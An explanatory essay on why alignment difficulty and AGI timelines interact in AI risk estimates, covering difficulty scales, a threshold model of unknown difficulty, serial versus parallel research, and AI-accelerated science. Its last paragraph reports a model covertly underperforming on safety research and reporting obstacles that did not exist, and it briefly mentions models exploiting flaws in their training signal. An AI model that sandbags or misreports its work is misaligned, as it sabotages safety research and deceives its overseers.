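# Why difficulty and timelines cannot be fully separated in AI risk estimates

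## What do "alignment difficulty" and "timelines" mean in an AI risk estimate?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the worry is about that last case. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares it to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but the reverse is very hard. People overseeing a system far more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position, and the results could be disastrous if the system's goals conflicted with theirs.

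Estimating how likely such a disaster is also requires a view on when systems of that kind will exist, which people in the field call their "timelines". Timelines usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and someone with "short timelines" expects AGI soon. A careful timeline spreads probability over many years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so "experts expect AGI in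 2050" would overstate the forecast.

The date also depends on what counts as arrival. For that panel, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, though one might expect the two to arrive at nearly the same time. Two forecasters may therefore give different dates mainly because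 they are answering different questions.

The risk estimate is usually called p(doom), shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates also vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, and Elon Musk has said around 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, puts it at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

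A p(doom) combines opinions about several things into one number. Suppose two people both say 20%. The first expects AGI within three years and thinks alignment is a manageable engineering problem that companies may well be too hurried to finish. The second expects AGI around 2060 and thinks alignment is extremely difficult, but that 35 years is a long time to work on it. They agree on almost nothing except the number, and the same news should affect their estimates differently. A forecast that AGI will come ten years earlier than expected should matter a great deal to the second person, but it can't matter much to the first, who already expects AGI within three years.

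### Two senses of "hard"

Suppose a teacher gives one class three hours to solve ten problems, and gives the next year's class one hour for the same problems. The second class will say their exam was harder, and in one sense they are right, since fewer of them will finish. But a student who works through the problems at home with no time limit will find them as difficult as they were the year before.

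"Alignment is hard" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that alignment requires a lot of research and testing, whatever the date. This is absolute difficulty, and it corresponds to the ten problems. It can also mean that people are unlikely to finish the required work before dangerous systems arrive. This is difficulty relative to time, and it depends on both the problems and the clock. If AGI arrives sooner, difficulty relative to time increases. Whether an earlier date should also change estimates of the required work is a separate question, but people easily confuse the two senses in ordinary speech.

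The post *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* describes three cases: alignment might come by default from ordinary training, it might need methods that researchers can plausibly develop, or it might need mathematical proof of a kind that nobody can currently produce. The post treats which case holds as independent of how soon AGI comes and how quickly it then improves. A commenter objected that faster progress leaves less time to solve the problem, so difficulty and the pace of progress must be correlated. The poster replied that how hard alignment is and how long people have are "conceptually distinct", even though one can combine them. The commenter partly agreed, separating the "intrinsic" difficulty of alignment from its difficulty "in practice", but maintained that even intrinsic difficulty is correlated with how suddenly AI becomes more capable.

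Two quantities can be different and still be correlated, as height and weight are. Distinguishing the senses of "hard" clarifies what each claim is about, but it doesn't establish whether evidence for one is also evidence for the other.

### Measuring difficulty with and without a date

The best-known picture of alignment difficulty comes from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. It is a line running from easy to hard, marked with five comparisons: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo program, P vs. NP, and impossible. (P vs. NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. When Olah drew the picture, mathematicians had worked on it for half a century without settling it.) The scale measures difficulty in the absolute sense, so a person can place alignment at "Apollo" without having any opinion about when AGI will come.

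Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the scale this way in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), rating difficulty by the nature of the task. Alignment belongs at the trivial or steam-engine end, Hubinger writes, if it only requires training away bad behavior that people can easily detect. It could reach the Apollo region if developers must oversee work too complex for any human to check, or must make sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can look. Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but thinks little evidence so far rules out the Apollo region, because the hard versions of these problems have yet to appear.

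Other scales also leave out dates. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks the possibilities by which techniques would be enough to align sufficiently powerful AI. Anthropic's 2023 statement has a coarser version with three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, alignment requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which can succeed with enough focused work. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable. "Enough focused work" describes an amount of effort but not whether anyone will have time for it.

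Michael Dickens addressed that omission in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), arguing that people could fail even at the easy end of Olah's scale. In one of his scenarios, the leading developer knows how to align a superintelligent system, but the work takes time, and the company builds the system before doing that work because it fears a competitor. Readers disagreed about whether this was a fair use of the scale. One said that a charitable reading of the scale already counts such dangers as part of the difficulty, which would place Dickens's scenario beyond the steam engine. Another took the scale to measure total effort, which could be crudely expressed as a number of person-hours.

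The second reading is more useful here because it can describe Dickens's scenario, in which the required work is small and people leave it undone anyway. On the first reading, developers' haste counts as part of the problem's difficulty, and Olah's scale becomes another way of stating the overall risk. Person-hours still only approximate the required work. Rough estimates put all the rocketry leading up to and through Apollo at about three and a half million person-years, and all the work on P vs. NP so far at a few thousand. P vs. NP nevertheless ranks as harder on Olah's scale because solving it requires a new idea, and no one knows how to get one by hiring more people. Required work has to include such discoveries as well as labor.

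A proposal on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, instead defines difficulty as a ratio. It is the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI if it held off until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the number of years it will take to build AGI in the world as it is. A ratio of 1 means that safety takes no extra time, and a ratio of 2 means that the careful route takes twice as long as the current one. The proposal gives rough values for the main camps: about 1 for machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem, between 1.1 and 1.5 for the leading AI companies, and a serious chance of 2 or more for many people at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism.

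The bottom number is a timeline. Write T for the years until AGI on the present course and D for the extra years that the careful route needs. The ratio is then

(T + D) / T = 1 + D / T.

Suppose AGI is ten years away and making it safe would take five years more. The ratio is 15/10, or 1.5, which is at the upper end of the range for the AI companies. If a surprising advance then convinces everyone that AGI is only five years away, but the extra work for safety still takes five years, the ratio rises to 10/5, or 2. Someone who held the companies' view would now be among the pessimists without having learned anything about alignment. The ratio would have stayed the same only if the extra work had shrunk in the same proportion as the time until AGI.

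The ratio is still useful to a government that wants to know whether the present course is adequate, because any value above 1 means that AGI will arrive before the required confidence does. It measures difficulty relative to time, although it is not itself a probability. But it doesn't show how much more time is needed. A ratio of 2 could mean that AGI is one year away and safety needs two years, or that AGI is 20 years away and safety needs 40. A one-year delay would be enough in the first case but would help very little in the second.

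Treating difficulty and timelines as separate variables avoids this, but any decision has to consider them together. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* maps strategies by alignment difficulty and by timelines, then combines the two when it concludes that very short timelines might force a shift toward buying time even if alignment is easy or only moderately difficult.

### What language models changed

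For years, people could treat alignment difficulty and timelines as separate questions because there was little new evidence about either. That changed with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing. They could do things that many people had not expected so soon, which was evidence about timelines. They also provided evidence about difficulty, because earlier writers on AI risk had often had to reason about advanced AI in the abstract, and here were actual systems that used human language and were fairly responsive to correction. The same product launch often provided both kinds of evidence.

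Joe Carlsmith, who writes about existential risk from AI, describes how people who weren't worried about misaligned AI often became much more worried after trying a new model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and finding it impressive. He allows that this can make sense for people who did not expect AI to get so much better so soon, which is a surprise about timing.

People can change their estimate of alignment difficulty for reasons unrelated to when advanced AI will arrive. For example, at the beginning of 2024 Hubinger gave a 5% to 10% chance that scaling up a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text, would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered this to between 1% and 5%, because models had grown much larger and the problem had not appeared.

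Most people who reported changing their minds did not separate the factors so neatly. In the thread *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, one participant's p(doom) fell from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously, while their timelines stayed the same. Another also lowered their p(doom) because of the same shift in public debate, but called the change moderate because timelines also looked shorter. The second participant had become much more optimistic about training AI to behave reasonably in normal situations, but less optimistic about AI-assisted bioterrorism and cyberattacks. A later comment in the thread took back some of the optimism about training, citing a former DeepMind employee's experience that larger models exploited flaws in their training signal more.

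The modest fall in the estimate was therefore the net result of several changes. A nearer date raised it, political attention lowered it, and views about the technology pushed it in both directions. Someone who hears only the total can't work out the parts, and the forecaster may have trouble too. This matters most when new information arrives. If AGI now looks five years closer, there is less time for the required work, so the forecaster's risk estimate rises. Many forecasters in this position also say that alignment looks harder. They may have learned something real about the systems from whatever brought the date forward, or they may be describing the lost time in other words. When can a forecaster treat "sooner" and "harder" as a single change?

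## How does the same amount of work become a different risk when the date changes?

Losing time can change an estimate in exactly the same way as facing a harder problem, as a one-formula model shows. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the model in 2014 for problems whose difficulty nobody can guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. By contrast, giving every child a laptop would be hard, but people could estimate the cost fairly well.

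The model assumes that each problem remains entirely unsolved until people have spent a threshold amount of resources, D, at which point it is completely solved. For alignment, D is the required work, conveniently measured in researcher-years. Nobody knows D, so a forecaster has to spread probability over its possible values.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that alignment will take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Treating every number in that range as equally likely is a strong opinion, because it implies 90% confidence that alignment will take more than 100,000. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude should give each tenfold step about the same probability, which here means a third each for 1,000–10,000, 10,000–100,000 and 100,000–1,000,000. This distribution is called "log-uniform" because it is flat on a logarithmic scale.

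Cotton-Barratt offers it as an approximation. The true beliefs of someone this ignorant would probably form a smooth curve with one hump, too wide to put more than about 30% of the probability on any tenfold range. A flat-topped box is a crude copy of that curve, but over the middle of the range it is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two. (By the 30% test, the forecaster in this example is already slightly overconfident.)

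If the box runs from x to y, the chance that people have solved the problem after spending z is the share of the box they have covered:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 takes about ten doublings, so each doubling of the work adds about ten percentage points. The ninth doubling adds as much as the second but takes 128 times as much work.

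### Adding a date

The date affects the formula through z, the amount of research people can do before AGI arrives. Suppose that on the present course they will have done 100,000 researcher-years by then. Their chance of success is ln(100)/ln(1,000), or 67%. If AGI comes so much sooner that they have done only 10,000, the chance falls to ln(10)/ln(1,000), or 33%, even though the problem is no harder.

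If the date stays the same but alignment proves ten times harder, the box runs from 10,000 to 10,000,000. The same 100,000 researcher-years again give a chance of ln(10)/ln(1,000), or 33%. If the date also moves earlier, the researchers reach only the start of the box, and their chance is zero.

| | 100,000 researcher-years done | 10,000 researcher-years done |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 67% | 33% |
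| Alignment needs 10,000 to 10,000,000 | 33% | 0% |

People succeed if they do at least as much work as the problem requires, so only the ratio of work done to work required matters. Doing a tenth of the work changes that ratio as much as facing a problem ten times as hard. When a forecaster's estimate of success drops from 67% to 33%, an outsider can't tell from the numbers whether the forecaster now expects less time or a harder problem. It could also be both, for example about a third of the work on a problem about three times as hard.

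How much work a nearer date removes depends on how people spread their effort over the years. If they do 10,000 researcher-years of work every year, having nine years instead of ten lowers the chance of finding the solution by 1.5 percentage points, while having one year instead of two lowers it by ten. But safety research has been growing, and Cotton-Barratt shows in a follow-up essay that if total effort grows by a constant percentage, the chance of finding the solution is the same in every year inside the box. If the total doubles every two years, for example, each year adds about five points to the chance of success, however far away AGI is. Models in which a later date lowers the risk, such as one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rely on some link of this kind between time and progress.

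Forecasters may disagree widely about that link. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, and reports colleagues' guesses of how many times more work the later problem would receive. The five guesses ranged from 1.4 to 30, with a median of 10. In the example above, cutting the work by a factor of 1.4 lowers the starting 67% by five points, and cutting it by a factor of 30 lowers it by 49. So two people could agree about the date and D but still disagree sharply about the risk, because they expect different amounts of research.

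A timeline is also a spread of dates, so the forecaster has to work out the chance of success for each date and then average the results. Suppose the early and late arrivals in the example are equally likely. Averaging their 33% and 67% chances of success gives 50%. Putting the average amount of work, 55,000 researcher-years, into the formula instead gives 58%, which is too optimistic. Each additional researcher-year helps less than the one before, so the work lost in the early case matters more than the same amount gained in the late one.

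### Separating the two changes

An outsider sees only the result, but the forecaster also knows the inputs. Inside the box, the two effects simply add. If the work done falls by a factor of a and the work required rises by a factor of b, the chance of success falls by

(ln a + ln b) / ln(y/x).

In the example both factors are ten, so each change accounts for 33 points and together they account for all 67. The order of the changes makes no difference. A forecaster who states both inputs can say how much of the new risk comes from the date and how much from the difficulty.

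This stops working when the chance of success reaches zero. Suppose the forecaster started with 10,000 researcher-years and a 33% chance of success. Either the change in date or the change in difficulty would be enough to reduce that chance to zero, and the other could not lower it further. Attributing the loss to one rather than the other would be arbitrary.

Other distributions cause a similar problem in the middle of the range. If the box is replaced with a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centered on about 32,000 researcher-years with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the chance of success starts at 69%, falls to 31% after either change, and falls to 7% after both. The first change lowers the chance by 38 points and the second by 24, so whichever change the forecaster considers first will look more important. The chance still depends only on the ratio of work done to work required,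 but neither change accounts for a fixed share of the loss.

Knowing something about the solution also changes the curve. Cotton-Barratt describes a problem that a slow, repetitive method would certainly solve, though people hope to find a quicker one. Suppose such a method existed for alignment and took 100,000 researcher-years. The original date would then guarantee success, while the early date would still give only a 33% chance, so moving to the early date would lower the chance of success by 67 points instead of 33. Using a single best guess for D has an even stronger effect. If a forecaster assumes that D is 32,000, success is certain with 100,000 researcher-years and impossible with 10,000. finm (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that people who are very unsure of a problem's difficulty should think it less likely that any particular amount of extra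 effort will be decisive. They should also think it less likely that the effort lost to an earlier date will be decisive.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a larger model that takes difficulty and the arrival date as separate inputs. It calculates how fast a charitable funder should spend its money to give AGI the best chance of going well. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. If the median arrival date is 2030, the funder should spend about 35% of its money each year if it thinks the problem is hard, and 25% if it thinks the problem is easy. If the median is 2040, the order reverses, and the funder should spend under 10% a year on a hard problem but about 18% on an easy one. The longer timeline gives it time to save enough to reach the steep part of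 the curve. A funder that knew only the overall probability of success couldn't choose between these plans.

So far the amount of work done has depended only on the date, but people may work harder when they are alarmed. Suppose they expect to do 10,000 researcher-years annually for ten years, then learn that AGI is only five years away. At the same pace, their chance of success falls from 67% to 57%. If governments and companies are alarmed enough to double the effort, they still do 100,000 researcher-years and the chance stays at 67%. Cook and Corlouer's model includes a "fire alarm" after which funders know that AGI is close. Spending 10% of the money during a six-month alarm raised the model's score, a discounted probability of success, by 36% compared with having no alarm. News that alignment is harder could also bring in more researchers, so a change in the work required would change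 the work done.

Calendar time may also matter independently of the total amount of work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that some research has a minimum duration. If so, 100,000 researcher-years of work done in two years could fail where the same amount spread over ten would succeed.

### Learning from failure so far

Each researcher-year that passes without a solution is evidence about D. Suppose people spend 10,000 researcher-years on alignment without solving it. Then D can't lie in the lowest third of the original box, so Cotton-Barratt cuts that part off and scales up the rest, which runs from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The median estimate of D rises from about 32,000 to 100,000, and the chance of success by the time the total reaches 100,000 falls from 67% to 50%. The forecaster now thinks alignment is harder in the absolute sense, only because the easy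 cases have been ruled out.

Oddly, the next doubling of effort now looks more promising than it did at the outset, because it would cover 15% of the new box, compared with 10% of the old one. That depends partly on the assumption that nothing takes more than 1,000,000 researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and which Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed for forecasting AGI. If the forecaster chooses one that also gives a 50% chance of success by 100,000 researcher-years, the chance by 1,000,000 is 75%, compared with 100% under the box.

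The same reasoning applies to efforts to build AGI. A report on timelines from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treated the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020, despite a sustained effort, as evidence about how much more effort it would take. A year in which nobody solves alignment and nobody builds AGI should therefore raise the forecaster's estimate of D, which increases the risk, and push back the expected date of AGI, which reduces it.

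Cutting off the low end makes sense only if people would have recognized success, and with alignment they might not. If Hubinger is right that the hard versions of the problem have yet to appear, nobody can yet test a method on the systems that matter most. A sufficient method could then already exist without anyone being able to confirm it, and the lack of an announced solution would be weaker evidence about D than the calculation assumes.

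*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who invents approaches one at a time. Some approaches are flawed and will never work. The sound ones eventually succeed, after a random delay that tends to be longer if the problem is hard. When an approach has produced nothing so far, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds at twice the rate if the problem is easy. After the solver tries one approach for a while without success, the chance that it is sound drops to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 60%. After the solver tries a second approach for the same length of time and fails again, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach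 is sound also rises slightly, to 43%, because a hard problem would explain why it hadn't worked yet. The best policy is to go back and give both approaches more time before inventing a third. A solver who knew the difficulty from the start would never have a reason to go back.

Suppose the solver instead keeps working on the same two approaches for nearly five times as long, without success. By then both are almost certainly flawed, and flawed approaches would have failed on an easy problem too. The chance that the problem is hard therefore returns to 51%, almost where it began. In the same way, 10,000 unsuccessful researcher-years spread over hundreds of different approaches to alignment would be much better evidence of difficulty than 10,000 on two. Cotton-Barratt's calculation includes only the total amount of work, so a forecaster who uses it should also ask how varied the failed approaches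 have been.

Time pressure can affect that variety. In a version of the model where the difficulty is known, Wu finds that making a very patient solver slightly more impatient leads to new approaches sooner. Making an already impatient solver more impatient delays them, because the solver would rather put off the immediate cost of inventing an approach. Impatience isn't quite the same as a deadline, but if deadlines work similarly, researchers who expect AGI soon may do different work as well as less of it.

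### If there is no threshold, or no solution

There may be no single moment when alignment is solved. Developers might make each model somewhat safer and then find that the next one needs more work. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Global Priorities Project's repost of the 2014 essay, asked whether all-or-nothing success was a realistic picture of technical progress. Cotton-Barratt replied that it isn't always a good one.

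In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that progress in fields made up of many separate problems also tends to grow with the logarithm of resources. One piece of evidence is that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research spending grew exponentially. If alignment is such a field, the formula might still hold, but 67% would describe how far the field had got rather than the probability that AI is safe. Converting that progress into a probability requires a view on how much partial progress reduces the risk. If a single unsolved problem is enough to cause a catastrophe, safety again depends on passing a threshold, and the hardest of the necessary problems may account for most of D.

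The logarithm may also be wrong for alignment, because it is a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of leading scientists, which fits a logarithm in mature fields but a square root in new ones. Under a square root, a tenfold cut in the work removes 68% of the progress. The same cut removed half of the chance of success in the logarithmic example, so an early date could be more damaging than the box suggests.

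Another reader asked how long one should expect to practice "Wingardium Leviosa", the *Harry Potter* levitation spell, before it works. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the model assumes the task is possible. The remedy is to multiply the result by the probability that it is. A forecaster who gives alignment an 80% chance of being soluble would lower the 67% to 53% and the 33% to 27%. The early date then lowers the chance of success by 27 points instead of 33, because extra time doesn't help if the problem has no solution. People who suspect that alignment is impossible should therefore estimate a higher risk but adjust their estimate less in response to news about timelines.

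Failure strengthens the suspicion that alignment is insoluble. A forecaster who starts with a 20% chance of that should raise it to 27% after 10,000 researcher-years without success, and to 43% after 100,000. Wu's solver never stops inventing new approaches if a hard problem is only slow to solve, but if the problem may be impossible, eventually no further approach is worth the effort of inventing it.

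## Does alignment research need calendar years, or only more researchers and machines?

The threshold formula gives ten researchers working for a century the same chance of success as a thousand working for a year. That is reasonable for parallel work, such as testing how a model behaves in 10,000 different situations, which a company can finish sooner by hiring more people. Other work is serial, meaning that some steps can't start until earlier ones end, so it takes a minimum number of calendar years however many people join in.

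Soares illustrates the difference with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares suggests that a more realistic staffing would be 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 consecutive years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

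The project therefore takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers have one year to spare. If an advance brings AGI two years closer, they will fail, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work immediately. A forecaster who counted only researcher-years would welcome the advance, because it finishes 90% of the work and takes away only two years. Soares designed the example to answer AI researchers who say their work makes AI more capable but helps alignment even more. He thinks these researchers are usually giving up serial time to get parallel work done, even though serial time is the bottleneck.

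The sudden failure at 25 years depends on knowing the length of the serial part exactly. Suppose instead that it could take anywhere from 5 to 50 years and is equally likely to fall within any doubling, such as 5 to 10 years or 10 to 20. The chance of finishing is then 72% with 26 years available and 68% with 24, so losing two years lowers it by about four percentage points. The same loss matters more when AGI is close, since going from seven years to five would lower the chance from 15% to zero.

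### Why it might take decades

Soares's examples of serial work come from theory. Soares thinks Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry each required someone to go away for several years and rethink the basic concepts. Sometimes progress takes even longer, because Soares reads the history of mathematics and physics as a series of slightly wrong frameworks. One generation builds a framework, and somebody has to grow up with it before they have both the skill to see what is wrong and the youth to find a different approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a field with five years left won't finish, however large and important it becomes. Soares considers even 25 years fast for such a process.

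Soares has also observed that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". People who can open up a new line of research tend to have their own view of the problem, so a second such person starts a second line instead of doubling the speed of the first. One reader with experience in academia found this unsurprising in such a small field. The reader guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same topic have between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-200 chance of seeing a new problem similarly and getting along well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form only 45 pairs, so probably none would match, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs, which would give about 5 to 25 matches. If the guess is roughly right, researchers fail to stack partly because there are so few of them.

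Soares thinks some alignment work can be done in parallel. The closer the work is to observing how existing systems behave, the more easily people can divide it up. The clearest case is what Soares calls "AI psychologizing", in which a large number of people study an artificial mind until they understand what it is thinking and how. Most of the person-years might eventually go into that. Much current research falls between serial and parallel work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, looks like work that many people could share, but another reader pointed out that people first have to discover how to interpret a given type of model at all.

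The historical examples are weaker evidence than they may appear. General relativity is famous because one person's new concepts transformed a field. This example shows that some problems need years of uninterrupted thought, but not how common such problems are or whether alignment is one of them.

### Sharing the work, or getting lucky

A commenter made a similar objection to Soares, arguing that mathematics and theory are almost uniquely serial among human activities. Engineers can divide most of their work, the commenter said, which is why technology advances so quickly in wartime. Another reader replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody works that out, the reader thought, an enormous number of engineers could help implement the solution and make small improvements.

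These two readers could both accept the toy model and still disagree about how much of the serial work remains. Most of it is done if existing techniques are already largely sufficient, as in Anthropic's optimistic scenario, but it has hardly begun if alignment needs a new theory of minds. When people call a problem hard in the absolute sense, they mean in large part that solving it requires a long chain of undiscovered concepts, so the number of serial years is partly a measure of difficulty.

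Parallel work may also shorten the chain of serial steps. Researchers can prioritize serial work only if they know which serial work to do, and they may need many experiments to find out. Without those experiments, a theorist could spend 25 years on the wrong concepts.

Developers may not need a complete theory of alignment. One commenter suggested that they could rely on practical methods good enough to align current models and the next ones, then use those models to improve the methods before building anything more capable. Under this plan, which the commenter called "alignment escape velocity", the date of AGI matters less than the interval between generations of models. If developers need six months to work out how to align each generation, they can keep up if they release one a year but will fall behind if they release one every three months. The commenter was hopeful because they expected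 AI to take at least a few years to go from the level of a "village idiot" to that of the mathematician John von Neumann. Even so, they thought developers would probably have to agree not to build systems that they couldn't yet align.

Even if alignment needs new ideas, researchers might find them early by luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a simple, robust alignment method won't arrive in time, because simple ideas can take decades to find. His example is the ReLU, a function used inside neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero. It is simpler than the S-shaped sigmoid that researchers used before and works better, but the field took decades to adopt it. One reply was that such discoveries depend on luck, so people still have perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of finding an idea within a few years even if it takes decades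 on average. Others answered that a clean method would need several insights, and that people usually find them before they know how to remove the unnecessary parts.

The table shows how the chance of success within five years depends on the number of insights needed. It assumes that the insights take 30 years in total on average, and that each could come at any moment once people have the one before it.

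| Insights needed, one after another | Same number of researchers | Twice as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% |

For the same average wait, a series of insights is much less likely to arrive early than a single insight. But doubling the number of researchers helps exactly as much as doubling the time, because twice as many people are looking for each insight. A series of insights therefore isn't enough to produce Soares's minimum of 25 years, which requires steps that nobody can skip, such as years of study before a researcher can see the problem clearly. If such steps exist, hiring more people gives more chances of success, but none of them can succeed until those years have passed.

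### Can AI labor replace calendar time?

AI might shorten even these steps, because a machine can think faster than a person. If one of Soares's 25-year chunks consisted of 20 years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments, AI that did the thinking ten times as fast would cut the chunk to seven years. Even instant thinking would leave the five years of waiting, unless researchers could learn the same things from fewer or shorter experiments.

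More AI researchers might not help. *A golden age of science is coming*, an optimistic essay from 2026, argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, because people can always build more chips and run more agents. More agents can work on more questions at once, but the essay leaves open whether huge numbers of them can solve a single problem much faster, which is what matters for serial work.

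In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much experimental time AI models need to make progress, which is closer to serial speed. They used eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed one experiment at a time, a separate coding agent ran it on a single chip, and the model used the result to design the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two trying each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

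The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours of experiments to get as far as the best human attempt did in 40. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A bigger cluster would not have had the same effect because, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, extra chips allow more experiments in each round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results. A model that chooses better experiments needs fewer rounds. If the same saving applied to the five years of experiments in the imaginary chunk, they would take a little over two years.

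Thinking can also replace some experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the test. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The models' accuracy was already halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the best that random variation allows.

The same tests give some reasons for caution. The quality of the models' final results after the full 40 hours has doubled only about every 15 months relative to the experts, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 official submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, which is a problem if alignment depends on new concepts. But none of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

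The tasks also had a clear score, which much alignment research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested fell to 49% and 40% of their previous efficiency, though the drops were not statistically significant with so few tasks. Judging which safety research is worth doing is harder to score than any of these tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated agreement for a human researcher was 77%, although the humans had discussed their disagreements before settling their scores.

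Theory is Soares's main example of serial work, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up theoretical fields first, because computers can check proofs automatically. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an early example, in which the company's Aletheia system had a week in February 2026 to work on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics and solved six.

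But a proof checker needs a precise statement to check. The serial work Soares has in mind is finding the right concepts for making such statements, and a computer can't confirm that a definition of "does what its users intend" captures what people mean. An example from biology comes closer to this kind of insight. A team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When one of the researchers described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system, it produced five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Having such an insight years earlier would save a lot of serial time, but the team knew this one was right only because they had already done the experiments.

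Other scientists are also finding that AI produces ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If a 40-hour week's work now takes 33 hours, and every hour saved comes from the serial part, then 25 years of research would take just under 21. That probably overstates the time saved, because the scientists also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output.

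Alignment researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, so they avoid one of the slowest kinds of testing. They still have to train models, test them and decide whether to trust the results. Even when an AI helps, the research slows to human speed each time the AI has to wait for a person. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that they followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise.

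Safety researchers have a particular reason to check AI models' work, because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes covertly underperformed on safety research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company's account of the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

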